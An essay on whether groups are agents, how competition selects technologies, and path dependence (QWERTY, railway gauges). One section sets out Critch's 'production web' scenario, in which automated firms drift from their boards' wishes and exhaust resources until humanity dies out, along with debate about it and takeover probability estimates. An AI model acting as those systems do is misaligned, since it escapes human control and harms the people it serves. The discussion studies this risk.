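A *group agent* is an organised collective that forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions that any intentional agent must meet. The agent must have states that represent how things are, as beliefs do, and states that represent how it would like things to be, as desires do. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there.

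The company seems to meet these conditions. Its minutes record the decisions that the site is safe and that the company will build, and its staff act on both decisions. Building the plant is a represented goal, and the company may pursue it as an end, for instance by hiring another contractor if the current one goes bankrupt.

List argues that such agents are real because social scientists need them in their explanations. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a game. List reasons that if people must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, they have a provisional justification for believing it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason. List doesn't extend the argument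 to every collective. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public project still act as individuals, even if they share an intention.

The strength of List's argument depends largely on whether social science needs group agents or merely finds them convenient. Economists who treat a firm as a single agent when they study its prices often look at its managers and their incentives when they study how it is run. The argument is stronger where treating a group as an agent reveals a pattern that studying its members would miss, but it is hard to know in advance how often that happens.

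The discursive dilemma gives more direct support because it rules out the simplest alternative, that ascribing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held this view in the 1970s. On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. The board would then be against building the plant, since every director is, yet it has resolved to build it.

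Pettit concludes that the group is a subject distinct from its members. He sees nothing mysterious in this, because a perfect copy of the members, including their judgements and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also reproduce the group's judgements. He even calls such groups persons, but "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no perception or memory of their own, and they form judgements only on matters relevant to their purpose.

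### Individuals in roles

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig denies that there are group agents. On his analysis, "the directors built a plant" means that a plant was built and all the directors contributed to building it. A company acts through people in roles. When its chair signs a contract, the company has signed, because the people concerned accept that the signature of whoever is chair counts as the company's. Ludwig regards talk of group agents as a manner of speaking and holds that individuals perform all the actions.

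Unlike Quinton's view, this one can explain the board's decision to build the plant. The decision amounts to the fact that people in the company now have to treat building as settled, whatever they think of it. That can be true even if every director thinks the plant is a mistake. Ludwig and Pettit could agree about everything that happens in the boardroom and still disagree about whether the board is an agent in addition to the three directors.

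In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) rejects List and Pettit's arguments in *Group Agency* (2011). Spiegel grants that describing a group as one agent is often simpler, but regards this as a practical convenience that doesn't show that the agent exists. The laws that describe a gas as a whole are also simpler than a description of its particles, yet physicists can derive them from the statistics of the particles. Spiegel thinks that AI-aided research might in time allow more and more group behaviour to be described in terms of individuals. That would weaken List's case, which depends on the lack of a good substitute for group agents. But the comparison with gases has limits, because a gas's pressure is real even though the particles produce all of it, and Pettit already grants that groups are nothing over and above their members in that sense.

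Spiegel argues that the dilemma shows only that an attempt to combine people's views has failed, and that List and Pettit bring in a group mind to complete it. Spiegel holds that members assent to some result, knowingly or not, and that theorists should look for ways to relax the conditions so that a consistent result becomes possible. But the premise-centred procedure already relaxes the conditions in this way. It produces a decision, and the three directors still have to build their plant. Spiegel's argument is more effective against the step from this result to a group mind, which the impossibility theorem doesn't establish. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) also challenges List and Pettit's realism.

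### Whether members intend what their procedure decides

The directors' assent to the procedure doesn't seem to mean that they intend whatever comes out of it, including the plant. Friends who draw lots for the last concert ticket intend the draw to decide who gets it, but they don't all intend that Maria should get it, even if she wins. Similarly, a director who votes before she knows her colleagues' views intends the board to act on its votes, but that doesn't mean she intends the plant.

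If a director can see how the others will vote, she can stop the plant by voting against a condition she believes is met, because each condition passes by a single vote. If the directors cared only about the outcome, one of them would presumably do this, and the company wouldn't build. The mechanism works only if members answer honestly, either because they can't predict the result or because they think honest answers matter more than the outcome. A director who votes honestly when she knows the tally foresees the plant but still doesn't intend it.

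Many members of large organisations never vote on such things. Pettit says that people can also endorse a procedure "virtually", by not using their power to leave or object. He argues that some endorsement has to be virtual, because a group that voted on every procedure would need a further procedure for each vote. But a shareholder can endorse a decision in this way without having heard of the plant, and people cannot intend something they have never heard of.

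The claim that nobody intends the plant is true only at first, because someone has to build it. Pettit says that no member need intend the result when the vote fixes the group's intention. Members form their own intentions afterwards, as an effect of the group's. Once the chair signs the contracts, she is aiming at the plant, if only because that is her job, and so is the engineer who runs the site. They intend it because the company had already adopted it as an end, at a time when no one intended it.

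Persuading the chair that the plant is a mistake would achieve nothing, since she already thinks so. But if one of the two directors who think demand is high enough changed their mind, a new vote would stop the plant. The board can therefore pass the adaptation test, because news about the plant's likely consequences can change what it does, but only by changing the vote on one of the three conditions.

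### Systems without a procedure

This mechanism requires a body that forms judgements and has to act on them. Pettit contrasts a political party with the public. A poll may find that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Critics could fairly accuse a party of contradicting itself if it adopted that programme, but not the public, because it has no procedure for reconciling its answers and nobody expects it to have one.

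Markets and power grids, like the public, have no procedure that turns their participants' separate decisions into a judgement that the whole system then has to act on. Buyers and sellers of wheat move its price, but they don't vote on premises and then have to trade at the price that follows. A grid contains companies with boards, and any of those boards might approve a power station that all its directors oppose, but the flow of current through the whole grid depends on what all the power stations and customers are doing at that moment.

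## How competition selects technologies and institutions

Firms and states often end up organised in similar ways, although no common procedure requires them to. One explanation is that rivals defeat, buy up or frighten those that choose differently. Japan's rulers, for example, deliberately limited the country's technology for more than two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and Japan, which had nothing to match them, had to open itself to trade. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen and its successors were hurrying to catch up.

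Dafoe, the political scientist who wanted to keep the word "determinism", thinks that this kind of pressure explains much of the history of technology, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

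### From many arrangements to one

Societies fight, farm and govern themselves differently, for reasons that may have nothing to do with efficiency. Some arrangements happen to give a group an advantage in war or trade, and neighbours that don't copy them tend to lose land, customers or independence. Over time, the surviving societies come to share the arrangements that helped them compete. This can happen whether their members wanted it, dreaded it or never thought about it.

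Farming may be the largest example. Dafoe notes that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, and that farming also brought inequality and war. Farming spread anyway, and a likely reason is that the same land feeds many more farmers than hunters, so farming peoples could outnumber their neighbours even if each farmer was shorter and sicker.

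Japan's new government deliberately built a modern army to stay independent. But nobody had to intend the overall result, in which every large state keeps such an army and none is safer for it. A practice can also spread without anyone deliberately adopting it, if the losers disappear instead of copying the winners. When farmers took foragers' land, farming spread across a continent even though those foragers never took it up. Similarly, the average price of bread in a town can change when failing bakeries close, even if the remaining ones keep their prices the same.

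The theory applies mainly to long periods and whole societies, because the competitive disadvantages of a choice take time to have an effect. Dafoe thinks constructivists were wrong to dismiss claims about long-run trends based on close studies of particular decisions, since such studies can't test those claims.

The mechanism also depends on other conditions. The rivals must be in contact, and Japan could resist the pressure for as long as no stronger power took much interest in it. The arrangement must also affect the outcome of the contest. Competition may force an army to carry rifles, but not to wear uniforms of a particular colour. The pressure also varies with the balance of power, so a secure state can keep habits that would ruin a threatened one.

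Some of Dafoe's evidence is weaker than the Japanese case. He points out that the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War, and that the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially at a steady rate, a trend known as Moore's law. These trends suggest that history is more than the sum of people's separate efforts, but they don't show that competition is the reason. Germany lost factories but kept many of its engineers, which may help explain its recovery. Chip makers used Moore's law to plan their work, so that trend was at least partly intended.

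### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar argument about a future economy run largely by machines. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue after a disturbance ("robust") and depend little on who performs which step ("agent-agnostic"). His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one person away from the restaurant.

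The walkers all intend to reach the restaurant, so the example illustrates robustness rather than unintended ends. In Critch's main scenario, the "production web", the participants share no such intention. Software companies start selling assistants that study a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade materials, construction and robots with one another, until they need nothing from firms outside the web.

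These firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts that judge companies by consumer welfare find no harm in them. Their board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

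Critch then retells the story with the roles changed, and every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports on the firms' activities. Countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce. He calls the pressure a control loop because it keeps eliminating slower ways of producing, whoever uses them. Shutting down or correcting one company's AI might therefore achieve little, so he recommends also reducing the pressure. He avoids calling such processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse people more than it would help them. He doesn't think the processes are all bad, since competition to find better ways of regulating AI could protect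 people.

The matching endings make Critch's claim precise by showing which details he thinks could change without changing the result. They are not evidence for the claim, since he wrote them. His argument is weak where it moves from firms that must produce to firms that no longer benefit anyone.

### How a goal can operate when nobody holds it

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want), questioned that step. Critch had written that each firm in the web was loosely "maximizing production". Christiano asked how this goal is implemented if none of the agents cares about it, and how the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears if all the machines have it. A firm that serves its owners will also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it can. Competition may force it to do all this without determining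 what happens to the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Human traders already compete, and Christiano thinks most of what they produce still turns into things people want.

Critch replied that the missing piece was a failure to bargain. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board to check that the board wants its decisions. These meetings slow the company, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may even hinder them.

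Christiano considered this simply a misaligned system. An assistant that keeps its employer content while drifting from what the employer really wants is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. Another participant wondered why the automated executives wouldn't negotiate the missing agreement themselves.

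The two were partly using "aligned" in different senses. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If 0.9999 is the chance that a single decision is right, the chance of a million right decisions in a row is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But this calculation assumes that one wrong decision is fatal, and a board that holds regular check-ins can correct mistakes. A slightly misaligned system might therefore be tolerable until its board stops checking, as Critch's boards do.

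Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do, because more output is a simple aim to agree on, while human values are hard even to state. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American manufacturers gave their methods to Chinese ones, they would lose money and competition would weed them out. If they sold the methods for a good price, they would be doing what Americans wanted anyway. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But their owners would presumably welcome that agreement too, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

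Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, objected that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion and China one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He argued that such a small number of powers could reach an agreement, and could make a large sacrifice while staying ahead of everyone else. Aligned AI advisers would also warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 percent at most.

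### Fifty years or five centuries

Much of the disagreement is about how large a disadvantage competitors face if they preserve human values. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is very small, and that firms that ignore those values would therefore gain ground too slowly to matter. Critch expects it to be large unless rivals learn to coordinate.

Suppose that growth-only firms, which reinvest everything and answer to nobody, start with 1 percent of all capital. The other 99 percent belongs to firms that spend something on keeping people safe, fed and in charge. To own half of all capital, the growth-only firms have to make up a factor of 99. If they grow by 14 percent a year and the others by 4 percent, this takes:

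ln 99 / ln(1.14 / 1.04) ≈ 50 years

If they grow by only 5 percent a year against the same 4 percent, it takes:

ln 99 / ln(1.05 / 1.04) ≈ 480 years

With the larger gap, most of the change would happen within a working life, and cancelling the growth-only firms' advantage would take a yearly tax of nearly 9 percent on their capital. A tax that high would give the firms a strong reason to move to a country without it. With the smaller gap, governments would have centuries to respond, and a tax of about 1 percent would cancel the advantage.

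In Christiano's own example, competition acts slowly. He estimated that if he saved 95 percent of his income while everyone else saved an average of 99 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

The size of the gap depends on which firms are compared. A fully automated firm might far outgrow one with human staff. But an automated firm can still pay dividends and obey its board. Compared with an automated firm that does neither, it loses only the dividends and the time spent on check-ins. Christiano expects this difference to be small. Critch thinks that small advantages add up, especially early on, when speed matters most. Neither offered a measurement.

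The firms that look after people can lose share while growing richer. In the 50 years of the fast case, they grow sevenfold, and their owners could buy more manufactured goods than ever. But the owners would struggle to get or keep things in fixed supply, such as land and political influence, because the growth-only firms could outbid them or take these by force. Critch's ending therefore requires scarcity or violence as well as faster growth.

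### Technologies that rivals left alone

If competition is as powerful as Dafoe's theory suggests, useful technologies should rarely go unused for long. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology, though he says many need further study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he sorts some of them by cause. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733. The English avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

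The shuttle and the sawmills show that competition can't select a machine that nobody has thought of or dares to build. They limit Dafoe's theory without contradicting it. The nuclear programmes are harder to reconcile with it, because the rivalry was intense and the weapon's power was obvious. Some of the states that gave up their programmes had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they sacrificed less than it seems. Still, the theory predicts at most that some powers will have the bomb, not how many, and the difference between nine nuclear states and thirty matters a great deal.

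Maas thinks his count of abandoned technologies is too low, because histories give more space to weapons that armies used than to those never built, and people tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes right, so a list of abandoned projects is bound to include some that were worth abandoning. Maas grants that cost and apparent unworkability explain some of the cases. He argues that the early electric car lost to petrol in the United States partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but a simpler possible explanation is that the batteries were poor.

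In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas defends the use of much older evidence. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and powerful society without writing, and Marshall Islanders made navigational charts out of sticks. Maas finds fault with five criteria that a determinist might use to exclude such societies as not truly technological civilisations. One criterion, close to Dafoe's theory, counts only societies that held out against their rivals. Maas objects that this introduces survivorship bias, because in a sample of winners, the winners' arrangements will always seem to be the ones that worked. History also contains upsets, such as the Sea Peoples' raids on richer and more elaborate states at the end of the Bronze Age.

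This objection is serious for anyone who judges which arrangement was fitter by which one survived. Someone applying Dafoe's theory can avoid it by naming the advantage, such as the range of a gun or the yield of a field, before looking at what happened. Heilbroner offered a different limit, because he thought technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism, where an "economic force field" guides it, than it did in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so they can't say which earlier technologies led to it. That is true, but Heilbroner's claim is about what happened once markets were in place, and the stick charts have little bearing on it.

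### Whether AI's course is already fixed

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, defend an unusually blunt version of determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may slow but that will still reach the valley floor. They conclude that AI systems able to fully replace human workers are inevitable, because such systems will be far more useful than tools that only assist people.

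They argue partly from simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Such cases are good evidence that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, at least among people who read the same science and hope to sell to similar customers. They are much weaker evidence about what a society then does with an invention.

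Shared science can't explain the similarities between Spain and the Aztecs, because the two societies had developed separately for more than ten thousand years. When Cortés arrived in 1519, both had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. Rivalry between them can't explain this either, since they had never met, though each had rivals of its own. But the Aztecs had no steel or guns, which is an important difference for a theory about military competition.

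Barnett and colleagues also discuss apparent counterexamples to their argument. They say the United States could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for nearly the same price, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning, they say, has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. This reply is reasonable on its own, but if every successful ban counts as a delay that hasn't ended yet, no evidence could show that humanity can refuse a technology.

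Barnett and colleagues claim, more carefully, that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This claim can be tested and is close to Dafoe's theory. It is also weaker than the essay's title suggests, because they accept that delay and regulation may be possible. A delay of thirty years would matter a great deal to people now in middle age. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also influence which technologies come first, so that safeguards might arrive before the things they guard against.

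The argument for full automation rests on comparing two ways to clean rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is a good reason to expect firms to buy the robots, but not to think that the robots will stop working for the people who own the rooms or that everyone else will be better off. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the way an economy produces things largely determines the society around it, but finds that the essay it answers gives almost no argument that the automated society will be good.

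*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. That describes this dispute fairly well, since Maas and the founders of Mechanize both cite nuclear weapons but draw opposite lessons. They disagree less about AI itself. Verfassungsblog lists several features that made restraint easier in the past, including long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Maas judged in 2022 that these were weak or absent for AI. The first is certainly absent now, because AI companies sell products at every stage of development.

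### Applying the adaptation test to selection

Competition passes the adaptation test as long as it keeps removing losers or making them copy winners. Suppose customers in Critch's scenario refused to buy from firms without human managers. Automating management would then lose money, and after some years most of the surviving firms would have human managers. Automation is therefore a means in this economy rather than an end, since firms drop it when it becomes unprofitable.

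Profitable production looks more like a pursued end. If a government banned automated managers, firms could automate their engineering instead, or move to a country without the ban, and output would keep rising. Managers intend their own firms' profits, but nobody has to intend the growth of the whole web, and some contributors may wish it would stop. This answers part of Christiano's question, because it shows how a goal that no agent holds can operate through the rule that decides which firms survive. He is still right that this rule only requires firms to produce, and leaves them free to give the proceeds to people.

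Like the exhaust from New York's buses, the loss of human control is a side effect that firms don't seek. If someone found a way to keep people in charge without slowing firms down or raising their expenses, no firm would look for another way to exclude people. Making human control cheap, or making its absence expensive everywhere at once, would therefore be enough to prevent the loss without stopping competition. The second option requires the kind of agreement that Critch's boards fail to reach.

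Selection by elimination also needs many competitors and many rounds. A town may lose several bakeries in a decade, but there are only a few nuclear powers and leading AI companies, and they seldom disappear, so their leaders adapt mostly by watching and copying rivals. Leaders who can see what a rival gains from a change can also see what would happen if everyone made it, and they are few enough to meet and discuss it.

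## How increasing returns lock in a standard

Competition can push people towards a technology because it works better, and some technologies work better mainly because other people use them. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and a common make of engine is easier to get repaired because more mechanics know it. Economists say that such a technology has increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each person who chooses it makes it more valuable to the next. When two such technologies compete, the one that gets ahead first may win.

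The economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road they drive on. Some drivers keep left and others keep right, until one side happens to get far enough ahead and everyone else joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the fact that it won doesn't show that it was better. Arthur turned this idea into a mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and the model became widely known when he published it as a journal article in 1989.

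### Two technologies and a line of buyers

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Each buyer waits until their old equipment wears out, then has to choose A or B at once and keep it. Buyers know exactly what both technologies offer at that moment. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it or cut its price. Half of the buyers are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. They arrive in random order, so the next buyer is equally likely to be either type.

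The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with numbers. When neither technology has any users, buyers value their favourite at 10 and its rival at 8. Each adopter then adds 0.1 to a technology's value for later buyers. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* people have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
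| S-type | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

An S-type abandons their own preference when A offers them more than B:

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*

0.1(*a* − *b*) > 2

*a* − *b* > 20

Suppose A has 80 users and B has 59. An S-type would get 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and so chooses A. That puts A further ahead, which gives the next S-type even more reason to choose it, and nobody ever chooses B again. R-types likewise switch to B if it leads by more than 20 users. The threshold is the strength of a buyer's preference divided by the value each adopter adds, here 2 / 0.1 = 20.

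Until one technology reaches the threshold, buyers follow their own preferences. A's lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type arrives, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a coin. This random walk ends, or is "absorbed", when either technology is 21 ahead, assuming that buyers who find the two equally good stick with their favourite. It must end eventually, because a run of 41 buyers of the same type would end it from any position. Such a run is extremely unlikely at any given moment, but it would happen sooner or later in an endless line of buyers. The walk usually reaches a threshold long before that, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 buyers.

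A's chance of winning depends only on its current lead, so *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the process as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present state. If A leads by *x*, its chance of winning is (21 + *x*) / 42, which is 50 percent at the start, 52 percent after one R-type adopter and 74 percent with a lead of ten.

Someone who knew all the payoffs could therefore predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. The winner depends on the order in which buyers arrive, which may depend on whose old machine breaks down first. Arthur calls such causes "historical small events", meaning anything the observer doesn't know about. Without increasing returns, they wouldn't matter in the long run. If adopters added nothing to a technology's value, A and B would each end up with about half of the market. If adopters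 reduced its value, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are taken, buyers would favour whichever technology was behind, and the market would again split about evenly.

Small subsidies soon stop working once the market has locked in. When A's lead reaches 21, paying S-types slightly more than 0.1 would bring them back to B. After another hundred buyers, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. Intervening is cheap early on, when nobody can tell whether it will be needed, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

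Neither winner is better for everybody in this version, but Arthur also showed how all buyers could end up with the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B stays at 4 while A's value rises. The first hundred buyers get a total of 1,495, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Each of them still chooses the better option available at the time.

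### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave this theory its most famous example. Christopher Sholes began developing a typewriter in Milwaukee in 1867. Its metal typebars swung up to print the letters and often jammed, so Sholes rearranged the keys to prevent this. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production and completed a layout close to today's. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. The rival Ideal keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

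David attributes this to touch typing, which from its beginnings in the late 1880s was adapted to Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn QWERTY, which gave offices more reason to buy those machines. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily switch layouts, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Engineers had designed each machine, but David describes the larger system of machines, typists and typing schools as "nobody's design".

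David also thought that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments suggested that the cost of retraining typists would be recovered within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) explains what was wrong with the Navy's trial of Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on that keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28 percent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to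 cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report doesn't explain how the typists were chosen, and a later researcher wrote that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had conducted the trial himself.

A government trial in 1956 had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY. The trial was small but better controlled, and it makes the ten-day claim very hard to believe. However, all its typists already knew QWERTY, so it is better evidence about whether typists should switch than about which keyboard beginners should learn. Anson, Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of one-handed typing by inverting the layouts to cancel out earlier practice. They found that Dvorak's one-handed layouts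 were faster from the start. For ordinary typing, Puffert reports estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage that range from a few percent to 10 percent.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that QWERTY had won by luck. Popular histories credit Frank McGurrin, who won a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 on a Remington. But a few weeks later Thomas Osborne typed 126 words a minute in Toronto on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. Puffert replies that David's explanation relied on typing schools rather than on one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but give no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over. This part of the dispute remains open.

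Neil Kay defended QWERTY on different grounds in 2013. He counted how often neighbouring typebars on an early Remington would have to print successive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. This would have happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay conclude in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to jamming rather than an accident. They also examined about 600 letters and other papers from Sholes's partner, James Densmore, and found very little about the keyboard. They take this as a sign that the partners were protecting a trade secret, but acknowledge that the layout may just have been one of many technical problems the partners had to solve.

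Kay's count is good evidence that Sholes chose his layout well, but it doesn't refute lock-in. QWERTY solved a problem with machines that nobody makes any more. Arthur had already described this as the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology for good reasons and can't easily leave it when those reasons disappear. Galbraith and Kay object that computer users can now rearrange their keys for free, yet hardly any do. They think QWERTY has lasted partly because it makes typists alternate hands often, which helps them type quickly. That may be so, but people who rearrange their keys still have to retrain and will find QWERTY on every other keyboard they use, so we would also expect few people to switch if QWERTY were locked in.

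### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divides path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In the second, people come to regret the choice but couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third, a better outcome was known and achievable, then or later, but people failed to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis think only the third degree is a market failure, and they doubt it happens often.

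Their main reason is that somebody could profit by preventing it. Suppose a company owned B in Arthur's second example. Paying the first twenty buyers just enough to choose B would cost the company about 63. By the hundredth buyer, B would be worth nearly 24 more than an unused A, and the company could charge for the difference. If early buyers also gained from later ones, as telephone users do, buyers who expected a large market might choose B without being paid.

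The owner of a standard can overcome a rival's early lead, as happened with video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS arrived there in 1977 with longer recording times, backed by several large manufacturers, and was outselling Betamax within months. But nobody owned the QWERTY layout in this way, and many standards have no owner who could recover the cost of promoting them.

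*Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (David, 1997) argues that the three degrees of path dependence are of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Puffert adds that by lock-in, David and Arthur meant a stable outcome that people can't profitably leave, so showing that a switch would be unprofitable doesn't count against their view. British railways, for example, used small coal wagons until after the Second World War. One historian estimates that replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons and had legal rights to compensation, so the railways couldn't keep enough of the savings to make replacement worthwhile. A solution followed soon after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries.

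To call this third-degree path dependence, one would have to show that the benefits outweighed the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons, which the historian didn't estimate. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of reaching an agreement like any other cost, which makes sense when deciding whether a government should intervene. But it means that an outcome everyone dislikes can count as efficient because people can't organise themselves to leave it, as with the queue on the Katy Freeway.

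### Railway gauges

Puffert's own research on railways avoids much of the argument about keyboards, because engineers have long had opinions about the best gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. This gauge comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but don't think the improvement would justify the cost of conversion.

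None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. The gauge has lasted because railways almost never replace everything at once, so new wheels have to fit old track and new track has to fit old wheels. A new railway also gains by using the same gauge as its neighbours, because trains can then run through without transferring their loads.

This makes the gauge a fairly good match for Arthur's model. Nobody owned it, and few early builders foresaw long-distance traffic. But a railway benefits from matching the lines it connects to, not from using the most common gauge worldwide, so different regions locked in different gauges. From the late 1830s some engineers chose broader gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, and later engineers chose narrow gauges for mountain lines because narrow track allowed sharper curves. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use.

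Railway companies there soon agreed on a single standard once traffic between regions grew, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Elsewhere the differences have lasted. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges, and Spain has not converted its network to match France's because of the estimated $5 billion cost. Every region that settled on one gauge chose one of the earliest gauges. Puffert attributes the waste mainly to limited foresight rather than market failure.

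### Lock-in under controlled conditions

Nobody can rerun history to find out whether Stephenson's gauge would have spread if his rivals had won the contract, but experimenters can repeat a contest many times. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people in a laboratory choose between competing platforms, one of which was worse by design, and controlled how much of a head start a platform had. Participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty repetitions, even when it had a head start, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that when platforms differed mainly in quality, markets tipped to the more efficient one.

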